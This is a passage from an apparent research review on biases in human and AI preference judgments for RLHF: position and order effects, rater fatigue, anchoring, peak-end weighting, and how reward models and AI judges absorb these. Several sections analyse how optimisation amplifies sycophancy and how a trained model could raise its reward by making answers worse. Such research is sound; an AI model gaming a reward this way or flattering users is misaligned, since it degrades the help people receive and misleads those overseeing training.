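The Bradley-Terry formula can include a preference for one position. According to *DIAL* (2026), which applies the idea to AI judges, this extension goes back to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. The simplest version adds a constant *b* to the difference in scores:

$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_2 - r_1 + b))}$$

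A positive *b* favours the second output. If two outputs are equally good, a 5.1-point gap means the second wins 52.55% of the time and the first 47.45%, so *b* = ln(52.55/47.45), or about 0.10. The value for the HelpSteer2-Preference data is slightly higher because Wang and colleagues remove ties before training. The second response wins 53.3% of the remaining verdicts, which gives *b* = ln(41.6/36.5), or about 0.13. Both calculations attribute the whole gap to position.

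A shift of this size matters mainly when a comparison is close. An output that is better by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale should win 73% of the time. With *b* at 0.13, it wins 76% of the time when shown second and 70% when shown first. The average is still 73%, so randomizing the order works well against this bias.

AI judges often have a larger position bias, and its direction varies. GPT-4o chose the first response three to seven times as often as the second in *EduBench* (2025). In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges leaned towards the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a small effect when AI judges ranked five responses at once. A response's chance of being ranked best ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its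 position, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

None of the human studies compared long reports, so the effects described here are predictions. A rater who spends ten minutes on each of two reports chooses right after finishing the second, when their memory of the first is older. The belief-adjustment model generally predicts a recency effect for complex material of mixed quality, so the bias towards the second output may grow with length. Raters who go back and forth between the reports should show less of this bias.

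### How earlier outputs change the standard

The outputs a rater has already seen in a session can change how the next one looks. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that a run of very subjective texts made objective features stand out more, so that the texts that followed tended to get lower subjectivity scores. This is an observation of a contrast effect, not an experimental result, though the paper mentions similar order effects in earlier work on emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. By the same logic, an average report would look worse after an excellent one than after a poor one.

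Contrast could also affect comparisons without producing an overall preference for the first or second output. If two outputs are equally good and both are better than the rater expected, the first raises the rater's standard and makes the second look worse. If both are poor, the first lowers the standard and the second looks better. In a sample with as many good pairs as poor ones, these effects would cancel out, and the second output would win half the time. Researchers would have to analyze good and poor pairs separately to find the effect.

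Earlier turns in a conversation help explain later ones, so their influence on raters is not always a bias. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared emotion ratings of utterances in their original order with ratings of the same utterances shuffled. The labels differed significantly, and raters agreed slightly more when the utterances were shuffled. Shuffling removes carry-over from one utterance to the next, but it also removes context that a rater may need. For raters judging a chatbot's reply to a follow-up question, losing context would probably be a bigger problem than carry-over.

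Standards can also drift because raters are still learning what is normal. In an experiment described in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), online workers saw a series of circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten bands, from the lowest 10% of the series to the highest. They couldn't change earlier answers, and they earned more for accurate ones. The paper compares them to competition judges, who have to rely on memory and often can't revise a score.

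A worker has nothing to compare the first item with in such a task. If the items come in random order and the latest of *k* items ranks *j*th from the bottom so far, the best guess of its percentile in the whole series is 100 × *j*/(*k* + 1). If the best of 20 items comes first, a sensible worker puts it at the 50th percentile. The same item would be put at the 91st if it came tenth and the 95th if it came last. A rater who is new to AI research reports is in a similar position. They may give an outstanding report a middling score at the start of the first day because they don't yet know how good the reports can be. Experienced raters already have a standard, so their scores should drift less from this cause.

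### Anchoring on an example

An example with a score attached can give raters a common standard. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested how such an example changes ratings of chatbots. In the study, 77 crowdworkers rated replies from three chatbots for readability and coherence on an open-ended scale. Each worker judged 50 sets of replies. Some also saw a standard reply to the same conversation, with a stated value of 100 on both qualities.

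Workers who rated both qualities on one screen gave an average rating of 72.94 with the example and 58.92 without it. When each quality had its own screen, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25. Santhanam and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a number or example people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it.

That interpretation is plausible, but the scale makes it hard to confirm. On an open-ended scale with no reference point, one worker's 60 could be another's 80. The example gave the scale a unit, so some of the difference may reflect how workers used the numbers rather than how they judged the replies. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number 100 from that of the standard reply. And because the example stayed on screen for every item, the result doesn't show whether the first output in a session can anchor scores for the rest. To test that,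 researchers could randomly assign raters an excellent or a poor first output and compare their scores for the next twenty.

The example also made workers more consistent with one another in three of the four comparisons. The largest change was in coherence ratings on a separate screen, where a standard measure of consistency rose from 0.15 to 0.73. In the fourth, readability on a separate screen, it fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Greater consistency is useful if it comes from raters learning what the scale means, but it would also rise if the example drew everyone's ratings towards 100. Agreement among raters therefore can't show whether an anchor has made their judgments more accurate.

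The layout and order of questions can also affect raters' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier work in which people labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The labels changed significantly when the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on separate screens, and when their order changed. An overall rating of an AI report may likewise depend on whether the rater has just scored its accuracy or its style.

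### Why comparisons resist some kinds of drift

A simple model shows which of these changes affect comparisons. Suppose a rater's impression of an output of quality *r* at time *t* is

$$x_t = a_t + k_t\,r$$

Here *aₜ* is how lenient the rater is at time *t*, and *kₜ* is how strongly the rater responds to differences in quality. If a rater becomes stricter during the day, *aₜ* falls, which lowers every later score on a 1-to-5 scale. In a comparison, the rater judges both outputs at about the same time, so *aₜ* cancels, leaving only *kₜ*(*r*_A − *r*_B), and the rater's growing strictness doesn't change which output wins.

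Carelessness does affect comparisons, because it lowers *kₜ*. If a fresh rater would pick the better output 73% of the time, halving *kₜ* reduces this to 62%. Comparisons also change if the rater starts to care about different qualities, such as brevity late in the day. *aₜ* cancels less completely when the two outputs are long, since the rater's standard may change between reading the first and the second.

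### What is known about tired raters

No published study seems to have measured how accurately people judge AI outputs after one, three or six hours of work. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated tired annotators in other labelling tasks. It found no such measurements in the literature it reviewed, so it assumed a loss of performance, such as 2% at each successive level of fatigue. Lv and colleagues capped their raters at 30 pairs of reports a day, but had no measured fatigue curve with which to judge whether that limit was strict or generous.

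Some evidence comes from related tasks. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for "autopilot", giving the same label many times in a row without thinking, in three people labelling texts by sentiment. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the annotators, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, which is also when agreement fell most steeply.

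The texts themselves could also explain this. If three labels are equally common, an attentive annotator gives the same label to an average of 1.5 texts in a row. If one label fits 60% of the texts and the other two fit 20% each, the average is about 1.8. The study's kind of agreement statistic also tends to fall when one label dominates. To rule this out, researchers would need to give the same texts to different annotators at different points in their work.

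*Cascading Biases* (2022) found no sign that annotators took more shortcuts as they went on. Among people writing reading-comprehension questions, the number of examples each person had already done did not correlate significantly with working unusually fast (−0.09), putting in little effort (−0.01) or favouring the first option (0.02). But annotators gain experience as they tire, and these effects could offset each other.

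Speed is a poor measure of fatigue for the same reason. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) notes that people get faster at the start of a session as they learn the task. It used only each person's first 50 tweets, partly because of possible signs of fatigue later. A rater who spends half as long on the thirtieth report as on the first may have become more skilled or started skimming.

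Developers could test these explanations against each other with check items, which are pairs where one output is clearly better. They could place these pairs at random points in the working day and count the raters' errors. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% with 80% power would take about 1,100 such judgments early in a session and another 1,100 late in it. Large rating projects could spread these over many raters at little extra cost.

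### Long documents and safe scores

The most relevant evidence on long outputs comes from machine translation. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares two years of an annual contest in which bilingual raters score translated news articles from 0 to 100. In 2019, raters saw and scored one sentence at a time, then saw the whole article as a block of text and gave it an overall score. In 2020, they could see the whole article throughout, with each sentence next to its translation. Each year produced about 13,000 to 14,000 overall scores.

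Raters seemed to struggle with long articles in the 2019 version. Beyond 20 sentences, they spent no more time on the overall score as articles got longer. Their overall scores also matched their own sentence scores less closely as length increased. Yet raters' agreement with each other levelled off for the longest articles and ended up higher than in 2020, when it kept falling with length. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that large blocks of text discouraged raters, who fell back on "safe" scores that varied little between articles. Two raters who give nearly every article a 75 will agree almost perfectly, even if they have read little of the text.

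The comparison can't establish this because the two years used different articles and translation systems, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards instead of randomly assigning raters to an interface. The raters had also just scored every sentence, so a quick overall score may have been a reasonable summary of those judgements. A more specific prediction of safe scoring is that overall scores for long articles should vary less than the articles' average sentence scores. A randomised experiment could test this with AI reports of different lengths.

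The same data contain some evidence about peaks and endings. The average of the last five sentence scores correlated with the overall score at 0.883 in 2019 and 0.899 in 2020, compared with 0.845 and 0.861 for the first five. The worst sentence's score also correlated more strongly with the overall score than the best sentence's did, at 0.723 against 0.584 in 2019 and 0.736 against 0.628 in 2020. But the average of all the sentence scores had the strongest correlation in both years, at 0.907 and 0.923.

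These correlations have the same weakness as the chatbot regressions, because the same person scored the sentences and the whole article. The worst sentence's score could also be a better predictor than the best sentence's score partly for a statistical reason. If most articles contain at least one nearly perfect sentence, the best score hardly varies, so it can't predict much.

Raters spent less time on the later sentences, even though these predicted the overall score better. In 2020 they took 86 seconds on average over the first three sentences of an article and 51 seconds over the last three. Some of the early time was probably spent reading ahead. Still, a passage that gets less attention can apparently be more closely related to the final score, so reading times are an unreliable guide to position weights.

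Fatigue could also change the position weights, if attentive raters favour endings and tired raters, who skim, favour openings. The two invented reports introduced at the start have qualities of 3, 3 and 6 for Report A and 5, 5 and 3 for Report B. Raters who put weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on the three parts choose A 73% of the time. If tiredness changes the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 3.6 and B scores 4.6, and the raters choose B 73% of the time. Mixing fresh and tired judgments could then hide two strong but opposite order effects. Researchers could check for this by recording how long each rater had been working and estimating position weights separately for early and late judgments.

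### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions might also change what raters want from an answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user immediately over answers that move on to practical help. The strain could come from comparing answers to prompts that involve self-harm or abuse, or from content moderation work that the same people do. The paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no measured effect.

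An illustrative calculation in the paper shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the two answers would otherwise be evenly matched, the comforting one wins 53% of the time. This corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in a reward model's scores, about the size of the position shift in the HelpSteer2-Preference data. Randomizing the order wouldn't remove the comforting answer's advantage, because that answer gains in either position. Adding more raters who work under the same conditions wouldn't remove it either.

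The evidence for the premise is indirect. Psychological strain is well documented among content moderators but much less so among people who compare AI answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only companies with records of individual raters' work can test it. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

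Their other predictions are about the finished models, which outsiders can examine. An affected model should be especially validating when a user is distressed or lonely, but not when the user asks a neutral factual question. It should also be slower to suggest practical help, and less likely to refuse when a request falls between emotional support and a safety risk. But a company might train a model to behave this way on purpose, so finding the pattern wouldn't show that strained raters caused it. The planned pilot would only check whether the proposed measures of comfort and validation are reliable, by collecting five answers to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model.

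An experiment with raters would be more informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which they say would need ethical review. A company that already assigns distressing material could run the experiment without adding more, by randomising whether each rater did that work in the morning or the afternoon. Every rater would judge the same kinds of test pairs at midday, and any systematic difference between the two groups would come from what they had read that morning.

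## How a reward model absorbs raters' biases

Raters' strain, reading order and preference for good endings affect a reward model only if their effects remain after developers pool thousands of labels. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, if raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects act like extra noise, which averaging reduces. But if a state persists and pushes judgments in one direction, adding more labels doesn't remove its effect. The same reasoning applies when raters share a tendency to give some parts of an output more weight than others.

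### Random errors fade, but a shared lean stays

Suppose two outputs are equally good, but a lean that all raters share raises the probability of choosing the second from 50% to 50% plus *b*. The share of choices that *N* independent raters give to the second output then misses the correct 50% by an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}, \qquad p = 0.5 + b$$

Only the second term, the random error, shrinks as labels accumulate. If the lean *b* is 3 percentage points, 100 labels leave a random error of about 5 points, which is easily enough to hide it. With 10,000 labels the random error is half a point, so the share will usually fall between 52% and 54%, which is more precise but still off by about 3 points.

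Raters who work under the same conditions also share temporary influences, such as a badly worded instruction one week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the resulting correlations reduce the effective number of independent labels. By the standard formula, *N* labels with pairwise correlation ρ are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even at ρ = 0.01, 10,000 labels are worth only 99.

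Random errors have one lasting effect, which is to make preferences look weaker. If raters should prefer one output 73% of the time but press the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, the recorded figure is 68%, and the gap between the fitted scores falls from 1 to 0.78. The better output still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but a bias that raters share can give the worse output the higher score.

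### Fitting a reward to peak-end raters

The solid answer A and the uneven answer B from the earlier example show how this happens. The table gives the difference between their scores that a reward model would learn from each group of raters, assuming enough labels and that one rating point equals one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| Who supplies the labels | Share choosing B | Fitted score of B minus score of A |
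|---|---|---|
| Raters who average the passages | 30% | −0.83 |
| Raters who use peak and end | 82% | +1.50 |
| Half of each | 56% | +0.24 |
| Majority of three peak-end raters | 91% | +2.34 |

The third row illustrates Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's point about mixed data. The reward model is fitted to the average of the raters' choice probabilities, so it learns a slight preference for B that neither group holds. In the last row, majority voting strengthens the lean toward B. A vote among three raters removes some of their independent mistakes, but when all three judge by the same rule, it also overrides many of the A choices that one of them would have made.

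To score answers it hasn't seen, a reward model must learn features that predict raters' choices across many pairs. If raters judge an answer by its best and last passages equally, the model would give the quality of each a weight of one half, and the average quality of the whole answer would not improve its predictions. Training would have worked correctly, since the model would predict these raters' choices as well as possible. Whether real reward models learn such a rule depends on whether they can detect a passage's quality and position, which researchers can test by moving errors around in a text.

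### What optimisation does with uneven position weights

A reward model may also learn weights that depend only on position. Take six equally important passages and a reward of

$$r = 0.15q_1 + 0.10q_2 + 0.10q_3 + 0.15q_4 + 0.20q_5 + 0.30q_6$$

One more point of quality in the last passage adds 0.30 to the reward, three times as much as a point in the second passage. A language model trained on this reward can therefore raise its reward by making its answers worse. If quality drops by two points in the second passage and rises by one in the last, the reward rises by 0.1 while the average quality falls by a sixth of a point.

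Order alone makes a large difference to the score. If B's six passages could go in any order, the best order would score 6.85 and the worst 5.55. The best would beat the worst in 79% of comparisons, although both contain the same text.

The damage to average quality may be small if each further improvement to a passage is harder than the last. Suppose the effort of improving a passage grows with the square of the improvement, and the total effort available is just enough to raise all six passages by one point each. The reward is highest when the gains are uneven, with 1.66 points for the last passage and only 0.55 for the second. The average gain across all six is then 0.92 points, compared with 1 point if the effort were spread evenly.

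Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for such changes. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any measurable property *g* of an answer, including how good its ending is. If training maximises reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and finds the best solution, then

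$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

The covariance and the average on the right are taken over the starting model's answers, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The property becomes more common if the starting model's high-reward answers tend to have it. For small β, the change is roughly β times the covariance of *g* with the reward itself.

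A slight preference among raters can become something the model does nearly every time. In a hypothetical example, half of the starting model's drafts have an extra point of quality in the last passage, and the other half have it in the second. The drafts are equally good, but the first kind earns 0.2 more reward. Raters with these position weights would prefer it in only 55% of comparisons. After training, it makes up 55% of all drafts if β is 1, 73% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 20. Without training, generating four drafts and keeping the one with the highest reward selects the first kind 94% of the time.

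Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. They show that the direction of the change can reverse as β grows, because a few answers with extremely high rewards come to dominate. A test after light training may therefore not predict the result of heavy training. Some learning algorithms may also produce a peak bias that doesn't come from raters. In a toy task in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026), a small network overvalued a path with one large reward relative to a steadier path worth more in total. An adaptive optimiser removed the effect.

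### When the bias is harmless and when it reverses a ranking

Uneven weights don't always change the outcome. For two answers A and B with *n* equally important passages, the difference in reward is

$$r_A - r_B = (\bar q_A - \bar q_B) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left(q_i^A - q_i^B\right)$$

The first term is the difference in average quality, and the second is the distortion. If one answer is better by the same amount in every passage, the distortion is zero, because the deviations from 1/*n* add up to zero. The bias is therefore harmless when quality varies from passage to passage in the same way in all the candidates, even if they all have weak middles and strong endings.

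The ranking reverses when the distortion favours the worse answer and exceeds the difference in average quality. Suppose answer C has five passages worth 7 each and a last passage worth 4, while answer D has five worth 6 each and a last one worth 7. C has the higher average, 6.5 against 6.17, and should win 58% of comparisons. Under the weights above, C scores 6.1 and D scores 6.3, so C wins only 45%. If some passages should count more than others, their correct weights replace 1/*n* in the formula.

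Shapira and colleagues' formula gives a similar condition for training. If all of the starting model's answers have the property, or none do, the covariance is zero and optimisation cannot select for it. A property that appears in 1% of drafts also spreads slowly at first. But developers usually repeat the cycle of training and rating, and each round can increase the share of answers with the property. A bias that is harmless in the first round may therefore become harmful later.

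When all the candidates have the same shape, raters' choices can't show how much weight raters give each position, because any weights that add up to 1 predict the same choices. The reward model then fits the data equally well whether it weights passages evenly or counts only the last one, so its scores for a differently shaped answer depend on accidents of training.

### Preference models that drop the simple sum

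Researchers who train simulated robots from human feedback have written down several alternatives to even weighting. Their raters usually compare two short video clips. The standard model gives each step of a clip a reward *r*, which depends only on the situation *sₜ* and the action *aₜ*, and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t r(s_t^2, a_t^2)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

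A peak-end rater breaks this assumption. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) tried to reduce this risk by showing the two clips side by side, looping them endlessly and setting no time limit, so that people could review every part.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built recency into a simulated rater to test learning algorithms. In a clip of *H* steps, this "myopic" rater multiplied the reward at step *t* by 0.9 to the power *H* − *t*. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps would have just over half the total weight. The algorithms often did badly with another simulated rater, which flipped 10% of its choices at random. Random errors average out only with enough labels, and these tests deliberately limited the number of labels.

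**Hidden state.** Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, allow the reward at each step to depend on what came before. A person's total rating *G* of a sequence is

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The hidden state *h* is what the person carries forward while watching, and δ is the rule that updates it. Early and colleagues name the peak-end rule as one use for the model. Their example is a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and spends more of the budget on the moments that affect those ratings.

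The peak-end rule fits this formula if *h* stores the values of the best passage so far and the latest one. The reward for each new passage is then half of any rise in the best value so far, plus half of the change from the previous passage. For answer B, whose passages are worth 5, 9, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the rewards are 5, 4, −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to the peak-end score of 8.5. The third passage has a negative reward only because it follows a 9. A reward based on each passage alone cannot reproduce this.

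Early and colleagues tested the approach on five simulated tasks, such as reaching a treasure that counts only if the agent has already collected a key. On the key task, the mean squared error in the predicted total was 7.76 for a model that treated steps independently and 0.39 for their best overall design. The study shows that such models can learn dependence on the past, but it didn't test whether they recover human biases, because a program supplied all the labels and none of the tasks involved a peak-end rater.

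**Learned importance weights.** Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, add a weight for each step:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1 - \sum_t w_t^2\, \hat r_t^2\Big)$$

The reward at step *t* depends on everything up to that step, and its weight depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, like position weights, but the model learns them from people's choices. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, agents trained this way scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for agents trained with the standard model, 24 with Early and colleagues' type of network, and 59 with the task's true reward. In robot-arm tasks, the advantage over the standard model was only about two points.

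The learned weights jumped at critical events, such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping over. This resembles a peak effect, but a sensible judge would also weight the flip heavily, because a robot on its back has failed. The researchers supplied the labels themselves. Their model also did well with simulated raters who weighted every step equally, so some of its advantage probably comes from using the past, whatever weights the raters apply.

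Kim and colleagues train the agent using only the rewards, without the weights. This suggests that a position bias could be removed by letting the weights absorb it during fitting and then discarding them. That would work only if the weights contained nothing but the bias, and here they would also contain a correct judgment that flipping over matters.

**Regret.** Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a reason to care about how a clip ends. In their model, people prefer the clip that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

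$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big), \qquad P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

*V*\* is the most reward that an agent could still collect from a situation. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops before the car hits it. In the second clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because only the second includes any damage. Most people would still prefer the second, and the regret model predicts this preference because the first car ends in a situation with a very low *V*\*.

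Knox and colleagues tested the idea with 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned a delivery game. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the standard one and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of 57% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 54% for the standard model and 50% for guessing, which is a modest improvement. Agents trained with the regret model also did better when there were few labels, though both models led to nearly optimal behaviour when there were many.

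They also prove that, with unlimited data from raters who follow it, the regret model always recovers a reward with the right optimal behaviour, while the standard model can fail to. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any choice between clips of equal length. But it can turn a reward of -1 per step into +1, so that an agent that should finish quickly gets the most reward by never finishing.

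The regret model justifies extra weight on an ending only when something follows it. If two clips start in the same situation and leave no more reward to collect, the model reduces to the standard sum of rewards. It can therefore justify extra weight on the latest turn of a conversation that will continue, but not on the last page of a finished report. Knox and colleagues also note that the best-known uses of human feedback for language models treat a whole response as a single step. A reward model trained this way doesn't have to weight passages equally, so it can absorb any rule the raters use. Readers can't tell from its single score which rule that was.

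*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters judge an agent's behavior by how they expect that particular agent to continue, rather than by the best possible continuation. For example, a short route along a cliff is a good choice for an expert driver but a bad one for a clumsy driver. In the paper's human study, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A mistake near the end of an agent's run could therefore lower its rating both as a fault and as a sign of what the agent will do next.

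These models can represent uneven weights, but we can't tell from preferences alone whether the weights are mistaken. Early and colleagues note that their mathematics is the same whether the hidden state belongs to the rater's mind or to the situation being judged. They leave open whether an agent should maximise the reward with a rater's bias included or removed, but argue that the reward model must represent the bias either way.

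### Why ordinary checks can miss it

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found weaknesses in two checks developers might use to catch bad labels: asking raters to explain their choices and testing the reward model on held-out comparisons. In the first experiment, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. In four of each worker's trials, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one the worker had selected and asked why it was better. Workers failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

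One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. After the answers were swapped, the worker praised the other one, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. But only 21% of all the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5% described the answer the person had chosen and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. Many people who didn't object may therefore have at least partly remembered their choice.

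The 91% shows that a rater's written reason can fail to match the recorded choice without the rater noticing. It doesn't estimate how many preference labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the workers had chosen. The answers were at most 500 characters long, and the page showed only one of them. People who have spent 15 minutes on two reports might notice a swap more often, but nobody seems to have tested this.

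Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. Accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16.3% of the training labels were wrong for a small model, and when 32.6% were wrong for a larger one.

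The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of the stable accuracy that Wu treats as a failure of the metric. Random swaps shrink the score gaps without changing which answer should come first. For a pair with a true gap of 1, the gap should halve when 23.5% of labels are wrong, a rate between Wu's two figures.

The result was more worrying when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest answers. The smaller model then reversed 40% of its preferences compared with a model trained on the original labels, against 23% when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners. Random swaps leave most labels correct in every kind of pair, but this procedure made every close comparison wrong. It therefore works like a bias that raters share. A preference for good endings would also change the result most often in close comparisons.

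Accuracy may be even less useful for detecting a bias that real raters share. Wu's test labels were unaltered, but developers usually take their test labels from the same raters who labelled the training data. A reward model that has learned the peak-end rule would predict 82% of those raters' choices between A and B, while a model fitted to raters who average would predict 70% of theirs, so the bias would make the reward model look more accurate. Methods that give suspicious labels less weight have the same problem, because when most raters share a bias, the labels that look suspicious come from the few who don't.

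## Where in a long text reward models and AI judges notice errors

A reward model can learn to weight passages by position as raters do only if its score depends on where in a text a good or bad passage appears. Three studies from 2026 examined position in long texts, and their results differ on where an error or interruption has the most effect.

### Planted errors in long responses

For *Long-form RewardBench*, researchers had a Gemini 2.5 model answer each of 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then made pairs of answers that differed in only one passage, which contained a planted fault in one version and was similar but harmless in the other. Some faults were false statements that GPT-4o wrote to suit the surrounding text, and the rest were ready-made harmful phrases.

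The number of insertion points grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, giving 36 combinations of length and position. This matches the total of 7,200 pairs if each combination has 100 pairs for each kind of fault. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so only broad patterns are reliable.

The researchers tested two models. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is a classifier, the usual kind of reward model, which outputs a number. GPT-4o was a generative judge, which gives its verdict in words. The classifier was more accurate when the error came near the end, and response length made little difference. GPT-4o was more accurate when the error came at the beginning or end than in the middle, and its accuracy fell as responses got longer. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't summarise the size of these differences.

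Accuracy is also an indirect measure of position weights. Suppose a classifier gives the middle of a text a weight of 0.05 and the end a weight of 0.30. If its scores contained no random error, it would still score the clean version higher every time, wherever the fault was. The average drop in score at each position would be more informative, and it is easy to calculate from a classifier's output.

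The finding that length hardly affects classifiers is about the length of the response. *LongRM* (2025) reports that strong reward models fall below 50% accuracy once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, but the difficulty in that study was relating a response to the right part of a long input.

AI judges supplied most of the preference labels in the main benchmark. For four of its five subsets, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen answer beat each of three others. For the fifth, mathematical reasoning, the researchers checked whether solutions were correct. When GPT-4o chose directly among the four answers, it picked the labelled winner only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the subset, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o's preferences therefore seem to depend heavily on the judging procedure.

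The planted-error test avoids this problem because the version with the error is worse by construction. But the test measures how well a model detects errors, not how well it agrees with people. GPT-4o also wrote the false statements it later had to detect.

### Interruptions in reasoning and errors in financial documents

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* found that the beginning of the text mattered most. AI judges saw a factual question, a short answer and the reasoning that had led to it, and said whether they were certain the answer was correct. The researchers inserted four common-sense sentences, unrelated to the question, either before or after the reasoning. In one version the sentences were true, and one said that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In the other version all four were meant to be false, and the same sentence said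 100 days. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted. The percentage that were correct was 44.8%.

| Judge | No insertion | True, at start | True, at end | False, at start | False, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
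| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Most of the effect came from the interruption itself. Inserting true but irrelevant sentences lowered acceptance by an average of 21 points at the start and 7 at the end. Making the sentences false lowered it by only another 2.5 points at the start and 4.2 at the end, and the judges varied widely. The study is therefore good evidence that early interruptions affect these judges more, but weak evidence about where a false statement matters most. The insertions had no bearing on the answer, so an ideal judge would have ignored them all.

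He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, gave models a task closer to proofreading. They collected 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese and averaging several thousand words. GPT-4o inserted errors such as impossible dates, wrong units and contradictory figures, and 4,123 errors remained after five experts checked them. The models had to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error.

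The researchers also divided each document into a beginning, a middle and an end. Across nine models, scores averaged 7.1% for errors at the beginning, 6.5% in the middle and 10.4% at the end. Seven of the models scored highest on errors at the end, one of them by only 0.01 points. Qwen3-14B scored highest at the beginning, with 22.7% against 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest in the middle.

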